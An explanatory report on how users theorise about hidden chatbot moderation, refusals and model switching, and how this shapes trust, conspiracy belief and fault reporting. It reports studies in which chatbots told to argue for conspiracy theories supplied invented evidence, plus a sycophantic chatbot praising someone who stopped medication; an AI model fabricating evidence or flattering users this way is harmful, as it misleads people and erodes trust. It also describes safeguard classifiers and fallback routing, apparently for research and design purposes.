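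The best way to prepare is to save some tasks and their answers while the model seems to be working well. Running the same tasks again, in new conversations with the same settings and no saved memory, rules out several other explanations. If the nursery-school teacher had saved 20 plant questions and the chatbot's correct answers fell from 16 to eight, luck would be a poor explanation, because an unchanged model with an 80% success rate would show a drop that large less than 0.2% of the time. She would have good reason to think something had changed, but would need other evidence to tell whether the company intended it.

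## What mistaken theories do to trust and conspiracy belief

A user who suspects that a provider has secretly weakened its chatbot will probably trust the company less, but may still believe the chatbot's answers about medicine or history. Another user may have no complaint against the company and yet doubt every answer. A mistaken theory can therefore raise one kind of trust while lowering another.

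### Four kinds of trust

Trust in an answer is the belief that one reply is correct, while trust in the model is an expectation about its replies in general. Trust in the provider is about the company's honesty and aims. Trust in institutions is about bodies outside the chatbot, such as health agencies, courts and newspapers. The table gives the effects that some common theories would most naturally have.

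| The user's theory | Trust it would raise | Trust it would lower |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot looks facts up in a database | In answers, including wrong ones | In the model, once two answers conflict |
| The company censors the chatbot | In anything that looks like a slip | In the provider, and in correct answers on sensitive subjects |
| The company has switched to a cheaper model | In the earlier model | In the provider and in current answers |
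| The government decides what the chatbot may discuss | In sources that the government dislikes | In the provider and the government |
| The chatbot is honest but the company has gagged it | In the model | In the provider |

Almost half of the Americans in Mishra's survey believed that an AI looks up its answers in a database. That belief encourages too much trust, because a lookup seems to leave no room for invention or bias. A single remark quoted in *The Siren Song of LLMs* illustrates this reasoning. A participant who rated their own knowledge of AI at 2 out of 5 described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation".

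Evidence that a belief in censorship makes people reject correct answers is less direct. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) found that people who thought a chatbot was biased trusted it less and saw fewer benefits in using it for emotional support. However, someone who distrusts a chatbot may still believe its correct answers.

People can also distrust AI in general but trust a particular chatbot. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, describes an interviewee with a negative view of AI who trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent. The interviewee became wary only after noticing that it kept echoing their opinions.

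Distrust does not always protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured trust in a chatbot's morals separately from trust in its performance. Warning labels changed how people saw a chatbot that sided with them, but did not change its influence on them.

These distinctions may be less clear to users than to researchers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people whether AI chatbots are reliable, dependable and trustworthy, and whether they have integrity. Answers to the four questions were consistent enough to combine into a single score (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). People asked about chatbots in general may judge them as a whole, and separate the company from the model only when something goes wrong.

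### How a refusal could start a conspiracy belief

Suppose that in November 2024 a man hears a rumour that Donald Trump rigged that month's presidential election, and asks Google's chatbot, Gemini, about it. Gemini tells him it can't help with that right now. He notices that it answers his other questions, and decides that Google doesn't want him to know. He now trusts Google less. He also reasons that nobody would hide a harmless subject, so the rumour seems more likely to him.

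The argument that hidden moderation leads to conspiracy belief requires several steps. Users must notice an intervention, attribute an intention to it without good reason, and lose trust in the provider as a result. Their distrust must then spread from the provider to the subject the chatbot refused to discuss. Each step could happen without the next.

Gemini did give such replies. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven chatbots that month, counting two modes of Grok separately, with questions that a casually curious person might ask about nine conspiracy theories. Gemini answered 36 of the questions with one of three stock replies, which said it was still working on how to discuss elections and politics and suggested a Google search. A general restriction on politics would explain the refusal the man received, and such a restriction is not evidence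 of whether the rumour is true.

The audit also found that safeguards varied with the conspiracy theory. Most chatbots countered claims about the September 11 attacks and Barack Obama's birthplace with facts. They were most likely to express disapproval when asked about the "Great Replacement", a racist theory about a plot against white populations, or the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. But they set out a range of possibilities when asked about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and often encouraged the user to investigate further.

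Someone who compared these replies could easily see a pattern in what the companies wanted to suppress. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves suggest that companies guard against racist answers partly to protect their finances, a motive they inferred from the replies because they couldn't see the rules either. Some differences have less suspicious explanations. The researchers point out that genuine questions remain about Kennedy's death, and that the claims about Trump were too new for chatbots to have much information on them.

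The audit covered only first replies from 2024 chatbots, so it doesn't show how current products respond. It also didn't measure whether any reply changed a user's beliefs.

### Noticing an intervention and supplying a motive

Users notice a flat refusal but miss many other interventions. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair replies from a chatbot (*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*). In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report any problem.

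After a session of asking the chatbot trick questions, participants on the whole trusted it more than before, whether or not they had found a problem. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many treated the session as a personal audit and took the absence of obvious faults as a sign of reliability. They checked for political favouritism or instructions for crimes, but a subtly biased chatbot could pass those checks.

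This suggests that discovering a fault does not always reduce trust. But the participants were exploring a helpful chatbot and had not come to it with a question that mattered to them. A person whose chatbot refuses to discuss a dead relative's vaccination may react very differently.

Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because people treat a chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned. The same habit could lower trust after a refusal, because people may read the refusal as a decision to conceal something.

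*The Siren Song of LLMs* comes closest to showing how people assign intention. In interviews, 34 people compared manipulative replies with neutral ones in 11 scenarios and discussed who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot gave references that looked made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company.

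Participants who noticed a manipulative reply and considered it deceptive often concluded that the company had designed it that way. Others suspected a technical fault, and a few blamed nobody. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

These interviews support the claim that people may see a company's intention in a chatbot's words, but participants also reacted in other ways. The interviewer asked about manipulation and responsibility, which may have led participants to look for someone to blame. None of the scenarios involved a refusal, and someone who gets one at home may simply ask something else.

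### From the company to the forbidden subject

A refusal or removal can make people distrust a provider, but it doesn't always. The social media users whom Mayworm and colleagues interviewed often formed a low opinion of a platform after it removed their posts. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals didn't lower people's opinion of the system, but these refusals were abstentions, and the chatbot didn't belong to a company that participants already had reason to suspect.

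The remaining step, from distrusting the provider to believing a conspiracy theory about the refused subject, has the weakest support. No experiment with chatbots seems to have tested it directly. Such an experiment would need to show that a refusal makes people more likely to believe the theory than an ordinary answer does.

Research on other media offers indirect evidence. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments with more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw simulated social media posts containing various measures against misinformation. Established measures reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. However, doubting a true claim is not the same as believing in a conspiracy. The comparison with chatbot refusals is also limited because these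 measures gave people something to read, whereas a refusal withholds it.

Research on freedom of speech is closer to the question of perceived censorship. A study described in PsyPost found more conspiracy belief in countries with less freedom of speech. People there may infer that their governments are hiding something, but these countries also tended to seem more corrupt and less democratic, which could also explain people's suspicion. The association with freedom of speech was no longer statistically significant after the researchers added another control.

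The same researchers gave people in France different information about freedom of speech there and then measured their belief in conspiracy theories. A similar experiment on chatbots could give one group an unexplained refusal, another a refusal with its true reason, and a third a factual answer. Measuring belief in the conspiracy before and after would show whether the refusal had any effect, and whether giving the reason removed that effect.

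### People who were suspicious before they asked

A rival explanation is that people who are already distrustful read refusals as cover-ups. On this view, the man who asked about the election already suspected Google and took the refusal as another example of what he believed. He might also have dismissed a factual answer from Gemini as propaganda.

Research on social media gives this account some support. PsyPost (2023) reports a study in which people who used social media more also believed more conspiracy theories, but only if they already had a strong tendency to think in terms of conspiracies. If the same is true of refusals, they would be linked to conspiracy belief mainly among people with that tendency. However, the study covered social media use in general, not moderation.

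Conspiracy believers don't distrust every chatbot. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a chatbot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four gave the mainstream view, and four opposed it or described climate change as a plot. In both of their experiments, with 177 and 58 participants, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than others did, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

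In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dolan (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, believers saw Infobot as fair because it put their views on an equal footing. This suggests that they respond to how a chatbot treats their views, and don't simply reject anything a machine tells them. But in the first experiment they spent less time on the mainstream articles than on the alternative ones, so trusting Infobot didn't mean giving both sides equal attention. Infobot also didn't refuse anything, so the experiments can't show how a refusal would have affected that trust. And as Dubey told Dolan, presenting fringe views alongside scientific consensus can make the two seem equally well supported.

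The two accounts are compatible, because a refusal could strengthen a suspicion it did not start. But they lead to different predictions about a person who trusts the provider and has never heard the rumour. An unexplained refusal should sometimes make even this person suspicious of the subject if hidden moderation creates conspiracy belief, but should have little effect if moderation only confirms what people already think.

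### Conversations that reduce conspiracy belief

FitzGerald and colleagues warn that bluntly shutting down a user's questions may do nearly as much damage as endorsing a conspiracy theory. They base this partly on the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it is meant to remove. But they call the effect well established in one part of their paper and disputed in another, and experiments in which chatbots argue with believers show little sign of it.

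Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the second of two experiments, one group discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, which presented evidence against it. The group's average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. The average in a control group, which talked to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs, changed by 1.4 points. Of the people who began above 50, 23% ended below it after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

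The first experiment, with GPT-4, tested why such conversations work. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, confidence fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. The experiment could detect only large differences, so the other features may have had smaller effects.

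The conversations worked even on people with fairly low trust in AI. When the researchers combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, the effect in this group was about 10.7 points, though it was larger among people who trusted AI more. Some participants who weren't persuaded complained that the chatbot was biased or untrustworthy. Distrust therefore weakens the effect of a good argument but usually doesn't cancel it, which is evidence against any strong version of the rival account.

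Not every study has found this effect. *REDUCING CONSPIRATORIAL BELIEF IN 2020 ELECTION FRAUD USING CHATGPT*, a very small study at the University of Maryland, found that the typical participant's views didn't change. It doesn't outweigh the larger experiments, but beliefs tied to party loyalty may be harder to change.

These experiments compare a factual conversation with an unrelated one, not with a refusal, so they don't show that refusing strengthens a conspiracy belief. They do give providers a reason to answer questions about conspiracy theories, because a refusal misses an opportunity to correct the belief.

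### Conversations that increase it

A chatbot can also argue for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then told the chatbot to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

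| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, that confidence fell to 10%. Corrections also worked on average, and in the first experiment they left people slightly less convinced than before the chatbot misled them.

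GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the models in the table. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The instruction was in the system prompt, where participants couldn't see it, so they couldn't know that GPT-5.2 wasn't following it.

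In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more when the chatbot had argued for the conspiracy. In the paper's pooled analysis, however, trust was higher after arguments against it, so it isn't clear which raised trust more. Either way, people who had just heard false claims did not become suspicious of the chatbot. Those who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade, whether the chatbot argued for or against the conspiracy. Trust based on a mistaken theory, such as the belief in a database, could therefore make a person easier to mislead.

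These experiments show what chatbots can do when someone instructs them to mislead, but they don't measure how often chatbots promote conspiracy theories in ordinary use.

### The belief in a silenced chatbot

In 2025 some users came to believe that a company was silencing a conscious being inside its chatbot, and they wrote to journalists and researchers about it. The argument about hidden moderation predicts these users' distrust of the company, but it does not easily explain why they trusted the chatbot so much that they wanted to rescue it.

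The evidence shows that people held this belief strongly enough to contact strangers. Their messages can't be used to estimate how many others shared it, since most people who believe something never write to a newspaper. Explanations of how the belief began are largely inferences from how chatbots work.

Suppose a woman has talked to a chatbot every evening for weeks. She asks whether it is conscious, and it replies with a stock phrase that it is only a language model. The change of voice suggests to her that somebody else wrote the reply. She asks whether it is allowed to speak freely, and the chatbot, which tends to agree with its users, hints that it isn't, much as Grok blamed censorship for its suspension. When she opens a new chat and its replies show no memory of her, she concludes that the company has erased its memory, but the product may not have carried over the earlier conversation.

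If a user believes that a chatbot is conscious but has been prevented from saying so, no reply can count against her theory. She takes a claim to be conscious as a confession and a denial as proof that the chatbot has been silenced.

She is right that providers influence what chatbots write about themselves, through training and system prompts, and that they have sometimes hidden these interventions. But a hidden instruction is not evidence of a hidden self, because whatever the model wrote without it would also be a product of training. Whether an AI system could be conscious is a separate question, and a chatbot's own statements are poor evidence for either answer.

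Chatbots' agreement with users may have done more than their refusals to produce such beliefs. One scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, adapted from a real incident, shows a chatbot praising a person who has stopped taking medication and feels a spiritual awakening has begun. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading a more careful reply to the same message, a comparison that a user at home would not have had.

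Dated transcripts could help separate these causes. If a user already believed in the silenced being before the chatbot first refused or denied anything, hidden moderation can't have started the belief, although later refusals may have strengthened it. If the belief appeared only after a refusal, that would better support the argument, though the chatbot's earlier habit of agreeing with the user could still have made the belief more likely.

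Correcting the belief may also be harder than in the experiments. Costello and colleagues admitted the deception and corrected people minutes after the chatbot had misled them. The woman has had weeks to grow attached to her chatbot, and she may see a correction from the same company's product as further silencing. A person with no connection to the company might have a better chance. *Just the Facts* cites a study in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

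## How theories change what users report

The people who believed that a company was silencing its chatbot wrote to journalists and researchers, who could not look inside the product. Only the provider can check its logs, correct a filter or retrain its model, so it needs to hear what users have noticed. Whether users tell the provider about a problem depends partly on their theories, which affect whether they think it is worth reporting and who they think could fix it.

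### Five kinds of report

| Kind of report | What the user does | Who receives it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | The provider | Later versions of the model, if the provider trains on ratings |
| Complaint | Writes to customer support | The provider | A bill, an account or a fault in the product |
| Appeal against a block | Says that a safeguard stopped a legitimate request | The provider | The safeguard, and sometimes the user's access |
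| Report of harm | Describes harm that an answer has caused or could cause | The provider or a public incident database | The model's safeguards and the public record |
| Vulnerability report | Describes a weakness that an attacker could use | The provider, often through a company that runs rewards programmes, or a security coordinator | The weakness itself, once someone repairs it |

OpenAI found that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). But a thumbs-down shows only that the user was displeased. If the teacher gives one when the chatbot refuses to answer her foxglove question, the provider can't tell whether she objected to the refusal or to its tone.

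Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users to report wrongful blocks through "Send feedback" and explains that these reports help the company narrow its safeguards. It doesn't promise to reconsider the blocked request. Organisations that do legitimate security or life-science work can apply for verification, which can reduce their restrictions.

The boundary between harm and vulnerability is less clear. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, defines an incident as an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Safety engineers call a condition that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security specialists call it a vulnerability. For example, a chatbot that calls cherry laurel harmless is a hazard, and an incident occurs if a child eats the leaves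 as a result and is harmed.

Specialists also struggle to choose a reporting channel. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about the channels OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Google defines four categories of prompt-based attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three.

### Where people would report a harmful answer

Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They then asked 24 eBay employees to evaluate feedback tools and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Each user imagined a problem with one of eBay's AI features, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it to the company.

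Participants readily chose the thumbs icons to report an unhelpful answer. For problems they considered more serious, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for another way to report them, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. Some expected, or at least wanted, to report the problem to the chatbot itself, and assumed this would allow a more detailed exchange.

Complaining to the chatbot makes sense to someone who thinks of it as the whole service, as everyone in Wang and colleagues' hotel study did with ChatGPT. But unless the product forwards complaints to staff, the user may get only an apology. The chatbot might also claim to have passed the complaint on, just as the programming chatbot answered "Understood!" to a command that didn't exist.

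The wording of a form can also keep users from recognizing the right option. One product's list of problems included "overactive refusal", but a user whose harmless question a chatbot has just declined may not realize that the phrase describes what happened. In the tests, people seemed to take "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and they doubted they could judge whether something was illegal.

eBay funded the study and employs two of its four authors. The 13 users were also imagining problems with online shopping, so their behaviour shows how a form can confuse people but not how many real harms go unreported.

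### Theories that keep reports away

A user who thinks that a wrongful block is deliberate policy may see no point in reporting it, since the company already knows. The nearest evidence comes from social media. Mayworm and colleagues describe earlier research by DeVito in which transfeminine TikTok users avoided reporting transphobic posts because they thought TikTok's reporting tools couldn't recognise the abuse. One person Mayworm and colleagues interviewed themselves said that reporting people who mocked others' pronouns on Instagram made no difference, and added, "I've tried it!" This person's theory came from a failed report, and such a theory can in turn discourage further reports.

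A chatbot's block can be both policy and error, as with Anthropic's deliberately broad safeguards. A toxicology student who blames policy may be right about why the classifier exists but wrong to conclude that reporting the block is useless. Blaming policy can also lead people to complain more. The #keep4o protesters posted for months objecting to decisions OpenAI had made deliberately.

A user who attributes a harmful answer to chance may not report it, whether or not chance was the cause. Suppose a chatbot wrongly calls laurel harmless in one answer out of 20. A teacher who sees that answer asks again, gets the right one and forgets about the mistake. But if 1,000 people ask the same question, about 50 will read that laurel is harmless, and the provider may hear from none of them.

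Other users may stay silent because they fear punishment. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined let people report anonymously. Anthropic's help page lists "account trust signals" among the factors the company considers when trying to reduce wrongful blocks, but doesn't define them. Someone whose question about poisons triggered a classifier could reasonably wonder whether complaining would draw more attention to it.

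The eBay tests give this idea little support. Most participants weren't very concerned about sending their user ID with their feedback, and some wanted eBay to have it so that the company could contact them. But someone who has asked a chatbot about illegal drugs has more to lose than a shopper reporting a bad product description.

A person who suspects a plot has little reason to report it privately to the suspected plotters, and may post the evidence publicly to warn others. But a public post doesn't prove that its author suspected anything. Longpre and colleagues think people post jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media partly because the proper channels are so confusing.

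### An invented example of 200 wrongful blocks

Users' theories about refusals could greatly change how many reports a provider receives about a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier wrongly blocks 200 questions about garden plants, each from a different user. If all the users think the block is an error and 20% report it, the provider receives 40 reports. If they all think it is a policy and 2% report it, the provider receives four. If half hold each theory and report at the same rates, it receives 22 (100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.02).

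A provider that expects 20% of users to report a wrongful block would estimate 20 blocks from the four reports, when there were actually 200. It might then fix a smaller fault first, such as one that blocked only 60 people but showed them all an error, because that fault would produce 12 reports.

Changes in the number of reports over time could be just as misleading. If a news story about hidden rules persuaded users that the provider was blocking their requests deliberately, reports of mistaken blocks could fall from 40 to four while the classifier kept making the same mistakes. The provider might then conclude that its latest update had reduced the errors.

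A provider can avoid much of this problem with blocked requests by reviewing a random sample of them, if its privacy rules allow that. It has no list of the harmful answers its filters missed, so it depends more on users to find those.

No study seems to have measured how often chatbot users with different theories report the same fault. Researchers have recorded what people say about reporting and how they use a prototype, and have counted the features of reporting forms. The claim that a theory can stop users from reporting is therefore an inference. Research on TikTok gives it some support for people who think reporting is futile, but the idea that people overlook harmful answers they consider random is only a plausible guess.

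A provider could test the first of these effects. After a block, it could tell a random half of users that the block might be a mistake, then compare how many in each half report it. It could also ask some of them what they thought had caused the block, to find out whether the message had changed their theory or had only reminded them to report it.

### What people complain about on Reddit

Public complaints give some idea of what users notice. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to pick out the problems and sort them into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risk. The model's categories matched the researchers' own for 87% of a hand-sorted sample.

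About 58% of the reported problems concerned validity and reliability, which covers invented facts and inconsistent answers. Another 16% concerned accountability and transparency, 9% security and resilience, and 6% safety. The researchers suggest that people mostly report what is obvious in daily use. Unclear content moderation made up only 0.42% and unclear model versions 0.54%, but these figures don't measure how often providers hide such information, because users can only post about problems they notice.

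Users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude said they got no reply to their feedback and support emails. Complaints about inadequate feedback channels were rare, at about 120 mentions, or 0.37% of the total. The posts don't show whether anyone at the companies read the emails. Senders who hear nothing can't tell whether staff ignored their message or used it to fix the fault, and those who already suspected a deliberate policy have another reason not to write.

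Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, so their sample over-represents popular complaints. It also leaves out anyone who reported a problem through the provider's own form and never mentioned it on Reddit.

### Real faults and wrong explanations

Providers would lose useful information if they dismissed every report that came with a doubtful theory. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people came across a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use and then investigated it.

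On Booking.com, dissatisfied guests gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that the site turned this into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Some thought the company was deliberately inflating poor hotels' scores, while others thought the calculation was wrong. Both groups could be right that the score was too high, even though they disagreed about why. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1, which Shen and colleagues consider a likely indirect result of the complaints.

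A theory can also give people something to test. In 2020 a Twitter user noticed that the site's automatic preview had cut a darker-skinned colleague out of a picture. Others suspected that the algorithm favoured white faces. One of them put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, users swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed him. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but after the protests it set out to rely less on automatic cropping.

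Testers miss such faults partly because they can't foresee every use, as Shen and colleagues point out in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). They cite a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Similarly, users noticed the faults in Claude Code before Anthropic's own tests reproduced them.

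Sometimes the theory is right. One of the people Mayworm and colleagues interviewed believed that Instagram's nudity rules discriminated against transgender and nonbinary users. The board that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Instagram's owner, later overturned the removal of posts by two such users and recommended that Meta clarify the rules.

Public attention is a poor guide to which complaints are correct. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. Their theory drew wide publicity and led to many lawsuits, but these failed and nobody proved the bias. The Booking.com users attracted little notice, although they had demonstrated the bias they complained about.

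These cases show that ordinary users can find faults, but not how often their complaints are correct. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so they were unlikely to find the many suspicions that were never confirmed.

### A form that keeps the observation

A report form should ask what happened separately from what the user thinks caused it, and the second question should be optional. If the form makes people choose between "bug" and "censorship" at the start, even users who had no theory have to give one. The table shows how the teacher might report that the chatbot refused her foxglove question, with some details invented.

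| What the form records | The teacher's entry | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request and reply | Her question about foxglove and the heart, and the refusal | Staff can repeat the request |
| Time and place | 3 March, 10:14, Leeds | Staff can find the log and check which local laws apply |
| Product, model and any notice | The website, the model's name, no notice | Staff can look for a change of model |
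| Other material the model received | Thirty earlier messages, saved memory on, no files | A classifier may have reacted to text she didn't type |
| Further attempts | One rewording, which worked | Staff can see what she has and hasn't tested |
| Consequences | A few minutes lost, nobody hurt | Staff can judge how urgent the report is |
| Her theory (optional) | "It has been told not to discuss poisons" | Staff may find an idea to test |

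Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but current reporting forms often miss some of this. To identify the model, most of the 12 systems provided only a field for its name or left the other details to an open text box. The forms had between seven and 53 fields in total, and a long form may put people off.

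The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of such material to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting them, since even submitting the evidence may be illegal. People reporting other flaws see only the relevant questions and must answer six. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports.

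The product could add the time, the model and the conversation to the report automatically. Many participants in the eBay tests expected their feedback to include the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned that the company might also receive data they hadn't entered, such as their location. One was displeased to learn that the form would send a record of the session. A chatbot conversation can be far more private than a shopping session, so the form should show people what it will send and let them remove parts of it.

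People also need to know that their report has arrived. In *Prototyping Compliance*, Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam (2025) asked nine designers to assess a reporting process modelled on Facebook's. European Union law requires platforms to make it easy to report illegal content. But the designers found the option buried in menus, and noticed that the process gave no confirmation or progress updates. Some thought this could discourage people from reporting. If the provider later told the teacher that the chatbot had refused her question by mistake, she would have reason to doubt her theory and to report the next refusal.

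## Ways to disclose what shaped an answer

To report the refused foxglove question, the teacher had to find out which model had answered, whether any notice had appeared and what other text the model had received. The provider's software has most of this information when it produces an answer, and could show her some of it.

The table begins with information that a user could read before asking anything and ends with information about a single answer.

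| What the provider discloses | When the user can see it | A theory it can correct | A theory it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and system prompts | Before asking | "The chatbot made up this rule itself" | "This rule is why it refused me" |
| A change log | After an update | "Nothing has changed, so I must be imagining it" | "The update caused this bad answer" |
| The name of the model that answered | With the answer | "The model I chose wrote this" | "They switched models to save money" |
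| A notice that a check fired | With the answer | "The chatbot took offence" | "The company is hiding the facts" |
| A reason category | With the notice | "They blocked me for my politics" | "The rule is only there to protect the company" |
| A list of memories used | Below the answer | "It forgets everything when I close the chat" | "This list is all it knows about me" |
| A sign that another run might differ | With the answer | "It changed its mind" | "The answer it gives most often must be true" |

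### Policies and change logs

A published policy shows which interventions are possible, but not which ones affected a particular answer. Readers also have to find the right document. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed three areas in which a check would pass a request to a weaker model, and promised to tell users each time this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post left out the hidden limit on requests about building advanced AI, which appeared only in the system card. Reading the launch post carefully could therefore have made someone more confident in a wrong theory.

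Change logs help people who have noticed a difference and want to know whether it is real. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an update would give GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone, so a user who found ChatGPT cooler that week could have checked whether the dates matched. In late October, OpenAI mentioned in its *ChatGPT Release Notes* that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in ChatGPT Work's default settings. People who always use the defaults could easily have missed the change.

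A log can list only the changes a provider knows about. Even a perfect log would have omitted the bugs that affected Claude in August 2025 until Anthropic found them.

### Labels for the model that answered

After the troubled launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post to make it clearer which model was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). That autumn, some ChatGPT replies carried the note "Used GPT-5" and an explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care.

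People disagreed about how visible the note was. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (Diana, 2025), one participant complained that the mobile app gave no sign of a switch and that the website showed it only when the user pointed at a tiny icon. Another quoted OpenAI's help page, which called the note "the source of truth" and warned that a model's statements about its own identity could be wrong. That warning is hard to reconcile with the assurance from the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025), that the chatbot would name the active model when asked.

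Similar labels appeared on later models. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user who had chosen GPT-5.5 reported that every reply was labelled "used GPT-5.4 thinking". The user's exported data also listed GPT-5.5 as the chosen model and GPT-5.4 as the one that answered. Both the label and the export showed the switch, contrary to the title's "silently", but neither included a reason for it. Four days after the company's support staff promised to pass the question to specialists, the user had heard nothing more.

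It is less clear what has replaced the note. OpenAI's current list of help articles, *ChatGPT*, has none about "Used GPT-5". *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains which model each setting uses, but doesn't describe a label on individual answers. It also explains that ChatGPT may switch models when a user reaches a limit. On the $200 plan, for example, someone who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* warns that older models may still route requests elsewhere for safety or personal finance features. Even users who read these articles would need a label to know when a switch has happened.

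When Claude's apps automatically switch a flagged request to a less capable model, they label the reply. Users can also turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, so they learn about the flag before reading an answer and can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Where a product records a switch between models also matters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded these switches in a separate log instead of in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models,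 but a tester who overlooked the log would have attributed both results to Fable.

### Notices and reasons

A notice that a check was triggered corrects the theory that the chatbot itself took offence, but it doesn't show the user what triggered the check. Claude's checks also cover text the user never typed, so someone may reword an innocent question several times when the cause is a web page the product fetched. A notice that distinguished "your message" from "other material" would save them that effort.

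Anthropic gives more detail to developers who build products on its models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a refusal code, a short explanation and usually one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. If another model takes over, a marker in the response names both models and the category that caused the switch.

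This system has become more informative since Fable 5 came out. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, described only three categories at launch. They wrote that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals shared a code, so a developer needed the category to tell which classifier had acted. The category can still be empty, which leaves the cause unknown.

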